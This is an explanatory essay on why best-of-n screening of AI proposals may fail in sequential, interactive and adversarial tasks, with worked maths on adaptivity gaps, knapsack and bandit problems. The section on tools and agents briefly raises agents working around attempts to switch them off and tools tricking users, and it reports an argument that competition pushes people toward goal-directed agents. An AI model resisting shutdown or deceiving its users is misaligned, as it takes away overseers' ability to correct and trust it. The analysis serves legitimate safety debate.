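# Sequential, interactive and adversarial tasks that resist parallel screening of proposals

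## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A company that wants to settle a lawsuit can use an AI system in two ways. It can ask for 100 draft settlement offers, score them all, and have its lawyers send the best one, in which case the system finishes its work before the other side sees anything. Or it can have the system handle the whole negotiation. The system then makes an opening offer, reads the reply, decides whether to concede or wait, and continues until the two sides sign or the case goes to trial. This takes weeks, and the system's offer in week three depends on what the other side did in week two.

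Parallel screening, also called generate-and-filter or best-of-n, means generating many proposals independently, scoring them before anyone carries one out, and using the best. Drafting 100 offers and sending the best is one example. A proposal here is a single output, such as an offer, a legal brief or a fixed list of moves, that does not change in response to events. The method appeals to people who worry about advanced AI because it seems to give strong results without a system that acts in the world in pursuit of a goal.

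One argument against screening proposals in parallel is that it will not work where it matters most. In negotiation, trading, litigation and campaigns (electoral or commercial), success depends on adapting to opponents and to feedback over time, and extra skill keeps improving results. If parallel screening cannot supply that skill, people who rely on it will lose to rivals whose AI agents pursue a goal throughout the contest. Competition would then leave people little choice but to depend on such agents.

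### Tools, agents and the appeal of screening

The contrast between the drafting system and the negotiating system is an example of the older distinction between tool AI and agent AI. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) describes that distinction while explaining why the charity evaluator GiveWell did not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores many routes based on distance and likely traffic and displays the best. The driver can take that route, change the settings or ignore it.

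Karnofsky described tools and agents as two-step procedures with the same first step, which is to calculate which action A would maximize some parameter P, given an existing data set D. A tool then displays the result, including A, its likely consequences and other high-scoring actions, whereas an agent executes A. In his account the two differ only in a replaceable final instruction, and Karnofsky thought that programmers could nearly always choose the display version. IBM's Watson, which answered aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as well have listed its top candidate answers with their scores.

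The data set D stays fixed while a tool does its calculation. If more information would help, the tool's output can include a recommendation to collect it, with reasons. People then decide whether to collect it.

Parallel screening is a form of tool AI in which a model samples many candidates, a scorer (a person, a second model or a simulation) rates them, and someone picks one. Its safety appeal comes mostly from the fact that the search stops once the candidates exist. If a lawyer reads the top few of 100 drafts, chooses one and discards the rest, no process remains that is still steering towards a settlement or that would have to work around anyone who tried to switch it off. Karnofsky accepted that a tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but saw no reason to expect it to trick its users on purpose.

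Eric Drexler, at the University of Oxford, built a larger design on the same idea and called it an "open agency". Generative models produce diverse plans, separate critics help people select among them, and most outputs are discarded. Systems with narrow tasks, budgets and schedules then carry out the chosen plan in increments, and independent monitoring guides revisions to it. The design therefore adds feedback to parallel screening, though its core is still generating and filtering proposals. It best fits jobs such as building a factory or developing a drug. Drexler allowed that a single agent may be efficient and unproblematic for board games and driving, where one player or driver makes decisions in quick succession.

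The hope persists in *Keep The Future Human*, a campaign essay that proposes redirecting AI development from superintelligence to tool AI, which it predicts will remain an enormous industry. A quantilizer is a more cautious relative of parallel screening. As *Explained Simply* describes it, a quantilizer picks at random from a few of the most effective actions on a list instead of always taking the top one, which makes it less likely to choose an extreme action that merely scores well.

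### What the best of n is worth

How much does it help to generate 100 drafts instead of one? Suppose that the quality of drafts follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the scorer measures quality accurately. Measure quality in standard deviations above the average draft. Write $\Phi(x)$ for the chance that a single draft falls below $x$, and $\phi(x)$ for the height of the bell curve there. All $n$ drafts fall below $x$ with probability $\Phi(x)^n$, because the drafts are independent. Differentiating gives the probability density of the best draft, and averaging over that density gives its expected quality:

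$$E_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\phi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

The integral has no simple closed form for general $n$, but it is easy to evaluate by computer. On average, the best of 10 drafts is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24 above. *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) gives 3.85 for the best of 10,000 and 4.86 for the best of a million.

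Suppose the average draft would cost the company $2 million, with a standard deviation of $100,000. Choosing the best of 10 drafts saves $154,000 on average. Going to 100 drafts saves a further $97,000, going to 1,000 another $73,000, and going to 10,000 another $61,000. Each step takes ten times as much drafting and scoring as the one before. The first few dozen drafts are therefore good value, but later ones are not unless drafts are nearly free, as they may be with a language model.

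Selecting each part of a draft separately can achieve more than selecting among the same number of complete drafts. *The power of selection* (2022), a mathematical essay on how far selection can push a random quantity, considers a total made of $k$ independent, equally variable parts. Choosing the best of $n$ versions of each part multiplies the gain by $\sqrt{k}$. If an offer consisted of four such parts, such as the sum, the payment schedule, the confidentiality terms and the release of claims, picking the best of 100 versions of each would put the whole offer about 5.0 standard deviations above the mean, higher than the best of a million complete drafts. The calculation requires parts whose values simply add up, so it doesn't apply to successive rounds of a negotiation, where the value of a second offer depends on the reply to the first.

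These figures all assume an accurate scorer. If the score captures only a fraction $f$ of the variance in true quality, and the rest is independent of the score, the expected gain is multiplied by $\sqrt{f}$. If $f$ is a quarter, the gain is halved, and the best-scored of 1,000 drafts is about 1.6 standard deviations above average in true quality. That is roughly as good as the best of 12 drafts chosen by an accurate scorer.

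The draft with the top score is also unlikely to be the best draft in a large batch. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* shows that when score and quality are imperfectly correlated, the chance that one draft comes first on both approaches $1/n$ as the batch grows, which is no better than picking at random. The winner will usually still be well above average, but its score will overstate its quality. TraderMath's *How Many Trials Stand Behind a Result* covers the extreme case, in which the scores are pure noise and no candidate is better than any other. The top scorer among 1,000 candidates still scores about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean.

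A cleverer selection rule does not remove the difficulty. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) studies methods that sample answers from a language model and use an imperfect scorer to choose among them. It proves that every such method will, in some cases, fall short of the best achievable result because of the scorer's error. The size of the shortfall also depends on coverage, which is roughly how readily the model produces good answers.

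### Convex payoffs

The gain from screening discussed so far is a gain in quality. Its value depends on how reward rises with performance. A payoff is convex if each further gain in skill is worth more than the last.

Suppose skill at some contest runs from 1 to 10 and the payoff, in thousands of dollars, is the square of skill. Moving from level 1 to level 2 raises the payoff by $3,000, from $1,000 to $4,000, while moving from level 9 to level 10 raises it by $19,000, from $81,000 to $100,000. A competitor with nine-tenths of the top skill therefore gives up 19 percent of the top payoff. The loss would be 10 percent if the payoff were proportional to skill, and about 5 percent if it were proportional to the square root of skill, so that each level added less than the one before.

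The shape of the payoff curve therefore matters when choosing between a safer but somewhat weaker method and a stronger one. A company loses little by using the weaker method if payoffs level off as skill rises. If payoffs are convex, a small gap in skill near the top causes a large loss, and the loss from the same gap grows as everyone improves. Convexity describes only how payoffs depend on skill. The shrinking return on extra drafts is about how much skill screening can produce, so both can hold at once.

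### The five premises

The argument against relying on parallel screening in contested fields has five premises.

1. Payoffs in negotiation, trading, litigation and campaigns are convex.
2. Performance in these fields depends on adapting to opponents and to feedback.
3. Independent proposals scored in advance therefore cannot deliver that performance.
4. Only an agent that stays in the task can adapt.
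5. Such an agent will have persistent, perhaps open-ended, goals.

The conclusion is that competition forces people in these fields to rely on persistent goal-directed agents.

The argument combines ideas from several writers who were mostly arguing about something else. It opposes a position held by Drexler and Karnofsky, and much of the case against that position comes from the essayist Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a long reply to the idea of tool AI. Premise 2 draws on Gwern's observation that methods which adjust as results come in can greatly outperform methods fixed in advance. In one of Gwern's examples, a statistical trial that researchers may stop early can often reach its answer with a fraction of the data that a fixed-size trial would need. Gwern's examples come largely from statistics and machine learning, so applying the point to lawsuits and election campaigns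 goes beyond them.

Premises 3 and 4 rely on a distinction from Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control*. A selection process can try out any option, gets feedback on each, and is judged only on its final output. Looking at one option does not change how good the next one is. A control process can take only one path, and each decision affects the result directly and also changes which options remain. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which has to correct its course as it flies and cannot go back and try another. Scoring 100 settlement offers is selection, but conducting the settlement talks is control, because once the company has offered $1.5 million, it cannot find out how the other side would have responded to an opening offer of $1 million.

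Suppose the other side answers the best of the 100 drafts with a new expert report that doubles its estimate of the damages. The other 99 drafts are still available, but the model wrote them, and the scorer rated them, before the report existed. Premise 3 is the general form of this problem. Under premise 4, the remedy has to be an agent that stays in the negotiation, reads the report and responds to it. Demski wrote the essay to clarify what researchers mean by "optimization" and drew no conclusion in it about markets or competition.

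Premise 5 is the step from staying in a task to having a goal. A persistent goal is a target that a system keeps steering towards over time despite obstacles. An open-ended goal has no built-in limit of time, scope or amount, so more effort or resources always help. "Settle this case by June for under $2 million" could be persistent without being open-ended, whereas "make the company as much money as possible" is both. The idea behind this premise comes from Nate Soares, who holds that reliable success at long tasks and behaviour that looks like wanting something are more or less the same fact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, had earlier made the broader claim that even a system that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide how to think. Karnofsky quoted that claim and found it vague, in a passage reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity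 Institute Objection 2*. Premise 5 covers only agents that stay in a contest and adapt.

None of these writers argues for premise 1, which is an addition. Combined with the other four premises, it implies that the performance parallel screening gives up is the most valuable part. Without it, someone could accept premises 2 to 5 and still reply that parallel screening gives up a little performance for a lot of safety, which may be a good trade.

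The step from the premises to the conclusion comes mainly from Gwern, who argues in an essay that users of agents will outcompete users of tools. Karnofsky had already addressed a version of this argument in 2012, under the heading "Race for power". People had suggested that developers would build agents to gain power quickly and outrace other teams. He replied that, even if this were true, the appropriate response would be security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

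## Sequential, interactive and adversarial tasks told apart

When the other side in the lawsuit answers the company's best draft with a new expert report, the company has three problems. The report contains information that nobody had when the model wrote the drafts, the other side produced it in response to the offer, and the other side gains whatever the company loses because of it. Premise 2, that performance depends on adapting to opponents and to feedback, combines these problems, but they come from separate properties of a task, and each makes parallel screening harder in a different way.

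### Three definitions

A task is sequential if later choices can use information that arrives after earlier ones. *Sequential Decisions*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives the example of a doctor who chooses tests and then chooses a treatment based on the results. This task is sequential but not interactive or adversarial, because testing does not change how the disease behaves and nobody benefits if the treatment fails.

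A task can take many moves without being sequential. *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (2011) describes the "blind robot" problem, in which a robot without sensors starts somewhere in a room and has to be certain of reaching a goal. In a room ten paces square with the goal in the north-west corner, ten paces north and ten paces west will work from any starting point, provided the walls simply stop the robot. Because the robot learns nothing on the way, it can only use a fixed list of moves.

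A task is interactive if other parties respond to what you do. For example, when a town publishes a bus timetable for the coming year, passengers respond by changing when they travel, but the town makes only one choice, and the passengers are better off if it chooses well. A task is not interactive just because other people are present. *Agent Design Space*, another section of the same textbook, treats it as reasonable to ignore other agents if your action won't change what they do.

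A task is adversarial if some other parties gain when you lose. In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one hidden bid and the highest wins. Your rivals gain if you don't win the item, but you move only once, and they cannot respond to your bid because they have not seen it.

Research on learning algorithms uses "adversary" more loosely, for whatever determines the payoffs. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives weather prediction as an example with an oblivious adversary, which ignores the player's actions, and stock market competition as an example with a reactive one. The paper also distinguishes a malicious opponent, who wants to hurt the player, from a self-interested one, who wants to do well. The other side in the lawsuit is probably self-interested, since it wants money and would accept a settlement that also spared the company a trial.

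Developers of AI agents make some of the same distinctions. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) surveys the simulated settings in which developers train and test agents. It calls a setting open-loop if the agent chooses all its actions after one initial observation, and closed-loop if the agent gets a new observation at each step. It separately labels settings as single-agent or multi-agent, but multi-agent covers cooperation as well as competition, so a task with that label may not be adversarial.

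### Why a fixed list is the wrong thing to score

Consider a task with ten rounds. In each round the other side makes one of three replies, all equally likely, and only one of your three possible counters fits each reply. A list of ten counters fixed in advance has a one-in-three chance of being right in any round, so it is right throughout with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{59{,}049}.$$

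On average it gets 3.3 rounds right, while a player who waits for each reply and then picks the matching counter gets every round right.

Generating more lists does not help, because all 59,049 possible lists have the same expected score before the first reply arrives. A model could write out every one, including the one that will turn out to be right, and the scorer would have no grounds for picking it. The waiting player needs only a rule with three entries, one for each reply. This rule is a small contingent strategy that someone could write down and check before the first round.

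The waiting player's advantage comes entirely from the order in which information arrives, not from the other side's hostility. It would be the same if a die chose the replies. If both sides had to move at the same time, waiting would be impossible, and a hostile opponent could hold any player to winning one round in three on average by choosing at random.

It also depends on how unpredictable the replies are. If one reply comes up 90 percent of the time, a list that repeats the counter to that reply ten times has a $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 percent, chance of being right in all ten rounds, and gets nine right on average.

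Scoring lists of moves can also lead to the wrong first move. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a player moves up or down twice. Going down first earns 20 whatever the second move is. Going up first leads at random to one of two places. In one, a second move up earns 30 and a move down earns nothing, and in the other the payoffs are reversed. The lists "up, up" and "up, down" are therefore worth 15 each on average, while the two lists that begin with "down" are worth 20. Someone screening lists will go down first, but a player who goes up, sees which place they have reached and then chooses the second move will earn 30 every time.

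Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, point out that rescoring the lists after every observation does not fully fix this. The planner still has to choose its first move using scores for fixed continuations, so it may never reach the place where it could gather useful information. They tested planners in a simulated maze with a goal in one of two places. Finishing at the goal earned 1, finishing at a wrong location with full control over movement earned −1, and a safe exit earned 0.33. A cue revealed where the goal was, but the agent then resumed from one of five locations at random. From there, a fixed move reaches the goal one time in five, for an expected reward of −0.6, so a planner limited to fixed lists does better to take the safe exit. The planners that solved the maze both placed a value on information and could make later moves depend on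 where they landed, while planners with only one of these features failed.

Some sequential tasks lose little when all the queries are fixed in advance. *Optimal schemes for combinatorial query problems with integer feedback* (Martinsson, 2022) discusses finding counterfeit coins by weighing groups of them on a spring scale. With many coins, a fixed scheme needs at most about twice as many weighings as the best adaptive one. In the board game Mastermind, one player guesses a hidden row of colours and learns after each guess how many positions are correct. How much adapting helps depends on the number of colours. If there are far fewer colours than positions, fixed guesses do about as well as adaptive ones, up to a constant factor. If there are $n$ positions and $n$ colours, fixed guesses need on the order of $n \log n$ turns and adaptive ones only on the order of $n$. With that many colours,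 a random guess nearly always gets zero, one or two positions right, so the answer carries little information. An adaptive player can use earlier answers to choose more informative guesses.

### Why the record is silent about untried moves

Interaction causes a different problem, which affects even a single choice. Suppose the town has ten years of passenger counts, all taken when the bus left at 8:10. If the town uses those counts to score a timetable with an 8:25 bus instead, it assumes that people will keep their old habits, when the purpose of the new timetable may be to change them.

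A farmer choosing a planting date can use last year's rainfall record to estimate what an earlier planting would have yielded, because the same rain would have fallen whatever the farmer did.

Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2014), in *Online Learning with Composite Loss Functions*, define the difference precisely by what a player learns after each round. The player may learn only the result of the move made, or also what every other move would have earned in that round. The second kind of feedback is complete against an oblivious opponent but not against a reactive one, because a different move in an earlier round might have changed the opponent's behaviour in this one. Against a reactive opponent, the player also needs what Dekel and colleagues call counterfactual feedback, which gives the result for every possible history of moves and is not found in ordinary business records.

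The town can still screen timetables if it has a good model of its passengers, perhaps from a trial on one route. A fixed list can work even when the task is interactive. Suppose in the ten-round task you know the first reply and exactly how each later reply depends on your previous counter. You can then work out all ten replies beforehand and write a list that is right throughout. But you cannot find that list by looking only at how the other side responded to other moves.

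### Rivals who work out the rule

An adversarial task adds the risk that an opponent will exploit the rule you use to choose. For example, if a bidder always offers 80 percent of what they think an item is worth, a rival who knows this and correctly guesses that they value the item at $100,000 can win by bidding $80,001.

Parallel screening always takes the candidate with the top score, so a rival with a similar model and scorer could run the same process and predict the result. *Agent Design Space* notes that it is often best to act randomly among other agents, because they can exploit deterministic strategies. Screening can allow for this by scoring different ways of randomizing instead of single bids. Geologists don't need to randomize where they drill, because the location of oil doesn't depend on their choices.

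### Auctions as boundary cases

The sealed-bid auction shows that opposition alone does not defeat screening. If the winner pays the amount of the winning bid, a bidder who values the item at $v$ should offer less than $v$, a practice known as bid shading. Write $W(b)$ for the chance that a bid of $b$ wins. The expected gain is

$$(v-b)\,W(b).$$

Suppose $v$ is $10, and that bids of $6, $7 and $8 win with probabilities of 50, 70 and 80 percent. The expected gains are $2.00, $2.10 and $1.60, so the bidder should offer $7. The rivals affect the calculation only through $W(b)$, and the bidder can score as many candidate bids as time allows before submitting one.

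Advertisers already do something close to this at very large scale. Qu, Kant and colleagues (2024), in *Double Distributionally Robust Bid Shading for First Price Auctions*, call bid shading standard practice in digital advertising. Because estimates of an advertisement's value and of rival bids are noisy, their method chooses bids that still perform well in the worst case within a set range around those estimates. It systematically beat ordinary bid shading on data from Yahoo. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Bid Shading in Real-Time Bidding Advertising*, describe a system at the Chinese company Meituan that handles billions of bid requests a day. Its developers trained a generative model by sampling several candidate bids and comparing their predicted gains. Premise 3 is therefore false if opposition is the only one of the three properties present.

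Other auction formats need less adaptation than they appear to. In a Dutch auction, the price starts high and falls until someone accepts. All a bidder learns before the auction ends is that nobody has accepted yet, so a bidder can choose a price beforehand. *Open vs. Sealed* (Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the format as strategically equivalent to a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays the bid.

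An English auction, with openly rising bids, is sequential, interactive and adversarial. Yet if each bidder knows what the item is worth to them, and that worth doesn't depend on what others know, the best strategy is to stay in until the price reaches that value, so one number settles every later decision. eBay's *Automatic bidding* service uses such a number. The buyer enters a maximum, say $200, and when a rival bids $120, eBay's software bids $122.50. The buyer has chosen a contingent strategy in advance, and the software needs no aim beyond the limit to carry it out. A fixed maximum works less well if the item's worth is uncertain, because a rival who drops out early may know something about it. eBay lets buyers who have been outbid raise their maximum, so they can change their minds for good or bad reasons.

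Sealed bids become part of a sequential task when the same bidders meet repeatedly. *The Bidding Games* (Seoev, Gremyachikh and colleagues, 2025) studies traders on the Polygon blockchain who compete to place a transaction immediately after someone else's and profit from price differences. Polygon had replaced open bidding wars with sealed bids that traders must submit within about 250 milliseconds. Traders cannot adapt within a single auction, but a bidding program that used the history of earlier auctions captured 49 percent of the available profit when it competed alongside existing traders, and it clearly outperformed static bidding strategies. Whether the task is sequential therefore depends partly on whether it is defined as one auction or many.

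### Sorting harder cases

| Case | Sequential | Interactive | Adversarial | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed-bid auction, held once | No | No | Yes | Each bidder moves once, without seeing the other bids |
| Automatic proxy bidding | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rivals can answer each bid, but one maximum fixed in advance covers the replies |
| Staged oil exploration | Yes | No | No | Each survey or test well guides the next decision, and the rock does not respond strategically |
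| Tutoring a pupil | Yes | Yes | Mostly no | The pupil responds to the teaching and normally gains when it succeeds |
| Chess | Yes | Yes | Yes | Each player answers the other's moves, and one player's win is the other's loss |
| Poker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Betting reveals information, and players win money from one another |
| Lawsuit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Each side answers the other's filings and offers, though both may gain by settling |

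Some of these answers depend on the details. Oil exploration becomes interactive if a company drilling next door changes its plans in response to the results. Tutoring becomes partly adversarial if the pupil wants a good mark without learning the material, since the pupil then gains when the test overstates what they know. A lawsuit also includes a judge, who responds to both sides but does not gain when either loses.

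### Hidden information, irreversible moves and time pressure

Hidden information often accompanies these properties and is easy to confuse with them. Poker and chess are both sequential, interactive and adversarial, but only poker has hidden information. A sealed-bid auction also has hidden information, since bidders don't know what the item is worth to their rivals, but they can't find out and bid again. This makes the scores for possible bids less accurate, though a single bid is still the right thing to score. Hidden information creates a need to adapt only if some of it is revealed while there are still choices to make.

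Irreversible moves make mistakes more harmful, which is a reason to screen more beforehand. Adadurov and colleagues compare litigation to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays and only one wins, because both sides spend money they cannot recover. They would be unable to recover it even if each side had to commit its whole budget on the first day and could learn nothing afterwards. Conversely, a tutor can often repeat a lesson if the first attempt fails, but still does better by watching how the pupil responds.

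Time pressure limits how much anyone can generate and score once the task has begun. In the National University of Singapore's *Environment types*, chess with a clock differs from chess without one only in that the situation changes while the player thinks. Huang and colleagues found it infeasible to score every possible bid within milliseconds, although each auction called for only one. A lawsuit usually allows far more time. The company may have weeks to answer the expert report, enough to generate another 100 drafts and score them with the report in hand.

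## What adapting is worth when surprises come from chance

In the ten-round task, a player who waits for each reply gets three times as many rounds right, on average, as a player with a fixed list. This ratio is the adaptivity gap, the best expected result of an adaptive plan divided by that of a plan fixed in advance. A gap of 1 means adapting adds nothing. With 100 equally likely replies instead of three, the gap would be 100, so premise 2 can hold very strongly even without an opponent.

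That task is an extreme case because a counter is worthless unless it matches the reply. In many tasks, a move keeps some value however things turn out, so the gap is often much smaller.

### Packing jobs into a day

Dean, Goemans and Vondrák defined the adaptivity gap in *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem* (2008), which studies how to pack items of known value and random size into a limited space. You learn an item's size only by putting it in, and you can't take it out again. The same mathematics describes choosing which jobs to do before a deadline.

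Suppose you have 10 hours and three jobs. Job A is worth 6 and takes either 2 or 9 hours, with equal probability. Job B is worth 5 and takes 8 hours, and job C is worth 3 and takes 1 hour. A job that is unfinished when the 10 hours are up earns nothing and ends the work.

The best fixed order is A and then C. Both fit however long A takes, so this order always earns 9. Doing A and then B earns 11 if A is short but only 6 if A is long, for an average of 8.5. An adaptive plan starts with A, then does B if A took 2 hours and C if A took 9. It earns 11 or 9, for an average of 10, which is 10/9, or about 1.11, times what the best fixed order earns. Checking the time once, after job A, is enough to get the whole benefit.

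Dean and colleagues proved that the gap in this problem is at most 4 for any set of jobs, so some fixed order earns at least a quarter as much as the best adaptive plan.

Adapting is also different from foresight. Suppose there are 100 jobs worth 1 each, and each is equally likely to take no time or longer than the whole day. Someone who knew the lengths beforehand would do only the quick jobs and earn about 50. An adaptive planner finds out that a job is too long only by starting it. That job then uses up the day, so the planner earns at most 1 on average.

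### When an overrun forfeits everything

Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, study a harsher version in which an overrun wipes out everything earned so far. Their example is a drone that collects samples on a limited battery and loses them all if the battery runs out. The planner must therefore decide when to stop as well as what to do next. They show that the worst-case gap in this version is between 2 and 8.47.

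A simplified argument shows why there is an upper limit. Suppose no job takes longer than a day, and let $V$ be the most value available from jobs whose expected lengths add up to at most one day, allowing fractions of jobs. An adaptive plan never starts a job after the deadline, so the jobs it starts take at most two days in total, one before the last job begins and one for that job. Since the planner picks each job before learning its length, the expected lengths of those jobs also add up to at most two days on average. The adaptive plan therefore can't earn more than $2V$ on average.

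A fixed plan can start with the jobs worth most per expected hour and stop adding jobs when their expected lengths total half a day. These jobs are worth at least $V/2$ in total. The chance that they overrun the day is at most one-half, because a quantity that is never negative can exceed twice its average at most half the time. The fixed plan therefore earns at least $V/4$ on average, which is one-eighth of the adaptive plan's ceiling. The expected lengths of real jobs rarely add up to exactly half a day, and allowing for this raises the limit on the ratio between the two plans from 8 to 8.47.

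### What a few looks achieve

Barak and Talgam-Cohen also count how often the planner checks the remaining time. Between checks, the planner works through a fixed list. They prove that a single check can improve on the best fixed plan by a factor of at most $1+\ln 2$, about 1.69, and that some sets of jobs come arbitrarily close to this limit.

In those cases, the first job is worth 1 and always fits, but it takes an unpredictable amount of time. Every other job needs more than half the day, so at most one can follow. A follow-up job that fits with probability $p$, where $p$ is between one-half and 1, is worth $1/p-1$. Adding it without looking earns

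$$p\left(1+\frac{1}{p}-1\right)=1$$

on average, which is no better than doing the first job and stopping. A planner who looks at the clock can choose the most valuable job that still fits. Half the time this is the job worth 1, and otherwise it is a smaller one. The average total is

$$1+\frac{1}{2}+\int_{1/2}^{1}\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)dp = 1+\ln 2.$$

Another of their examples shows how quickly the benefit of further looks can shrink. Many jobs are available, each worth 1, and each takes either almost no time or nearly the whole day, with equal chance. The lengths are chosen so that, if the jobs are done in the right order, another job always fits after a run of short ones but never after a long one. A fixed plan with one job earns 1. A fixed plan with two jobs earns 2 half the time and nothing otherwise, so it also averages 1, and longer fixed plans average less.

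With one look, the planner does a job, then stops if it was long or adds another if it was short. The planner earns 1.5 on average this way, 1.75 with two looks, 1.875 with three, and close to 2 with unlimited looks. The first look provides half of the possible gain from adapting, and the first three together provide seven-eighths.

For jobs in general, Barak and Talgam-Cohen can guarantee less. If every job is short compared with the day, the best plan with $k$ looks falls short of the best fully adaptive plan by a factor of at most about

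$$2\left(\frac{k+2}{k+1}\right)^{k+2}.$$

This limit on the loss is 8 with no looks, 6.75 with one and 6.32 with two, and it approaches 5.44 as the number of looks grows. To get the guarantee for one look, the planner schedules a third of a day's expected work, checks the clock, and then schedules a third of whatever time remains. When jobs can have any length, the limits are 8.47 with no looks, 8.26 with one, and about 6.44 with a larger but fixed number. The actual loss may be far smaller than these limits, but in some cases a planner with unlimited looks earns at least 18 percent more than the best plan with one.

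Limiting the number of looks has practical reasons behind it. Barak and Talgam-Cohen mention the cost of medical tests and of repeated follow-up prompts to a language model. A fully adaptive plan can also be very long if someone writes out every branch. In an example from Dean and colleagues with two types of job, the best plan for ten jobs of each type has at least 184,756 branches. Yet a short rule describes the whole plan: while both types remain, do one type when the number of hours left is odd and the other when it is even.

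### Diminishing returns

The gap is smaller when an extra choice never hurts and each addition is worth less the more has already been chosen. *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions* (Asadpour and Nazerzadeh, 2009) studies such problems, including placing sensors that may fail and giving free coupons to people who may not use them.

Suppose you can place two sensors, one after the other, and each works with probability one-half. Covering site X is worth 10 and covering site Y is worth 4, and a second working sensor at the same site adds nothing. The best fixed plan puts both at X and earns 7.5 on average. An adaptive plan puts the first at X, then puts the second at Y if the first works and at X if it fails. This earns 8.5 on average, so the gap, measured as the ratio of the two averages, is about 1.13.

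Asadpour and Nazerzadeh prove that the worst possible gap for such problems is exactly $e/(e-1)$, or about 1.58, so some fixed plan always achieves at least 63 percent of the best adaptive plan's value. They also show that the gap has no upper limit if adding something can reduce the total.

### When each attempt costs money

The gap between fixed and adaptive plans can be arbitrarily large when jobs have costs. *Pandora's Knapsack via Simple Policies* (Barak, Berlin and colleagues, 2025) adds a cost to each job, which the planner pays before learning how long the job will take. A job that overruns then loses money, whereas in the original problem it earns nothing.

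One of their constructions has ten jobs. Each is worth 2 and costs 1.9, so a job that finishes on time makes a profit of 0.1. Each job has a 90 percent chance of being short and a 10 percent chance of being long. If you do the jobs in order, each one finishes on time as long as all the earlier ones were short, but after a long one, any further job is very likely or certain to overrun.

A planner who can stop at any point will keep starting jobs until the first long one, which on average means starting 6.5 jobs and earning 0.65. A planner who must fix the number of jobs beforehand should do only one, for a profit of 0.1, because a second job would have a 90 percent chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10 percent chance of losing 1.9, an average loss of 0.1. With 100 jobs that cost 1.99 each and are long 1 percent of the time, stopping after the first long job earns 0.63 on average, compared with 0.01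 for the best fixed plan.

The important quantity is the ratio of a job's cost to its expected profit. Write $\alpha$ for the largest such ratio among the available jobs. In the ten-job example it is 19. Barak and colleagues compare five kinds of plan, from least to most adaptive:

| Plan | What the planner can do once work starts | Worst-case gap from the best fully adaptive plan |
|---|---|---|
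| Batch | Nothing, having paid for every job at the start | Grows in proportion to $\alpha$ |
| Fixed order | Pay for each job as it starts, until the list ends or a job overruns | Grows in proportion to $\alpha$ |
| Stopping | Also stop early | Grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\alpha}$ |
| Skipping | Also skip a job if too little time remains for it | Stays below a constant |
| Fully adaptive | Choose any remaining job at each step | None |

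A batch can also do far worse than a fixed order. Suppose one day is available for 1,000 jobs, each worth 1 and costing 0.9. Each job takes no time with 99 percent probability and two days otherwise. Paying for the jobs one at a time until one overruns makes an average profit of about 9. A batch plan pays for all its jobs first and earns their value only if they all fit, so its average profit is at most about 0.25, whatever the batch size.

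Skipping helps because the right response to a surprise is sometimes to move on to a different kind of job. A planner who can only stop must either quit or take a bad bet on the next job in the list. A skipping plan needs only an order and a minimum remaining time for each job, and the planner can write both down before work begins. In this problem, a short contingent plan therefore provides most of the value of adapting.

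The scorer also needs more than averages. Barak and colleagues describe two types of job with the same value, cost and average length. Each job makes a profit of 0.1. The first type takes no time with probability 90 percent and the whole day otherwise. The second takes 5 percent of the day about 95 percent of the time and the whole day otherwise. With enough jobs of the first type, an adaptive planner can make a profit of nearly 1. After one job of the second type, less than a full day remains, so any further job would make a loss on average and the total profit is 0.1. A planner who knows only the averages cannot tell the two types apart, even when free to adapt.

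### Learning from a few rounds of results

In the knapsack problems, the planner knows the odds and waits to see the outcomes. In many other problems, the odds are unknown too. A company with a million visitors to its website may have two advertisements and not know which works better. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". They measure performance by regret, which in this example is the reward lost by not showing the better advertisement every time.

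A company that learns continuously can change its choice after every visitor. In a batched version, it decides in advance how to treat a whole group of visitors and looks at the results only when the group is finished. *Batched bandit problems* (2015) analysed the case of two options, motivated partly by clinical trials that run in stages. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extended the analysis to any number of options.

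Suppose rewards are scaled so that their random variation has a standard deviation of 1, and the company reviews the results once, after $t$ of its $T$ visitors. Before the review, the company may lose an amount of order $t$, because it shows the worse advertisement to half of these visitors. It can then detect any difference larger than about $1/\sqrt{t}$ per visitor. A smaller difference may go unnoticed and add up to about $T/\sqrt{t}$ in losses over the remaining visitors. These losses balance when $t$ is about $T^{2/3}$. With a million visitors, the company should hold the review after about 10,000, and its regret will be of order 10,000.

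Further reviews repeat this trade-off with more data. Gao and colleagues show that with $M$ batches, which means $M-1$ reviews, the best achievable worst-case regret grows roughly as

$$T^{1/(2-2^{1-M})}.$$

For a million visitors, leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and the effect of the number of options, this gives:

| Reviews | Approximate regret |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 |
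| 2 | 2,700 |
| 3 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 1,250 |
| After every visitor | 1,000 |

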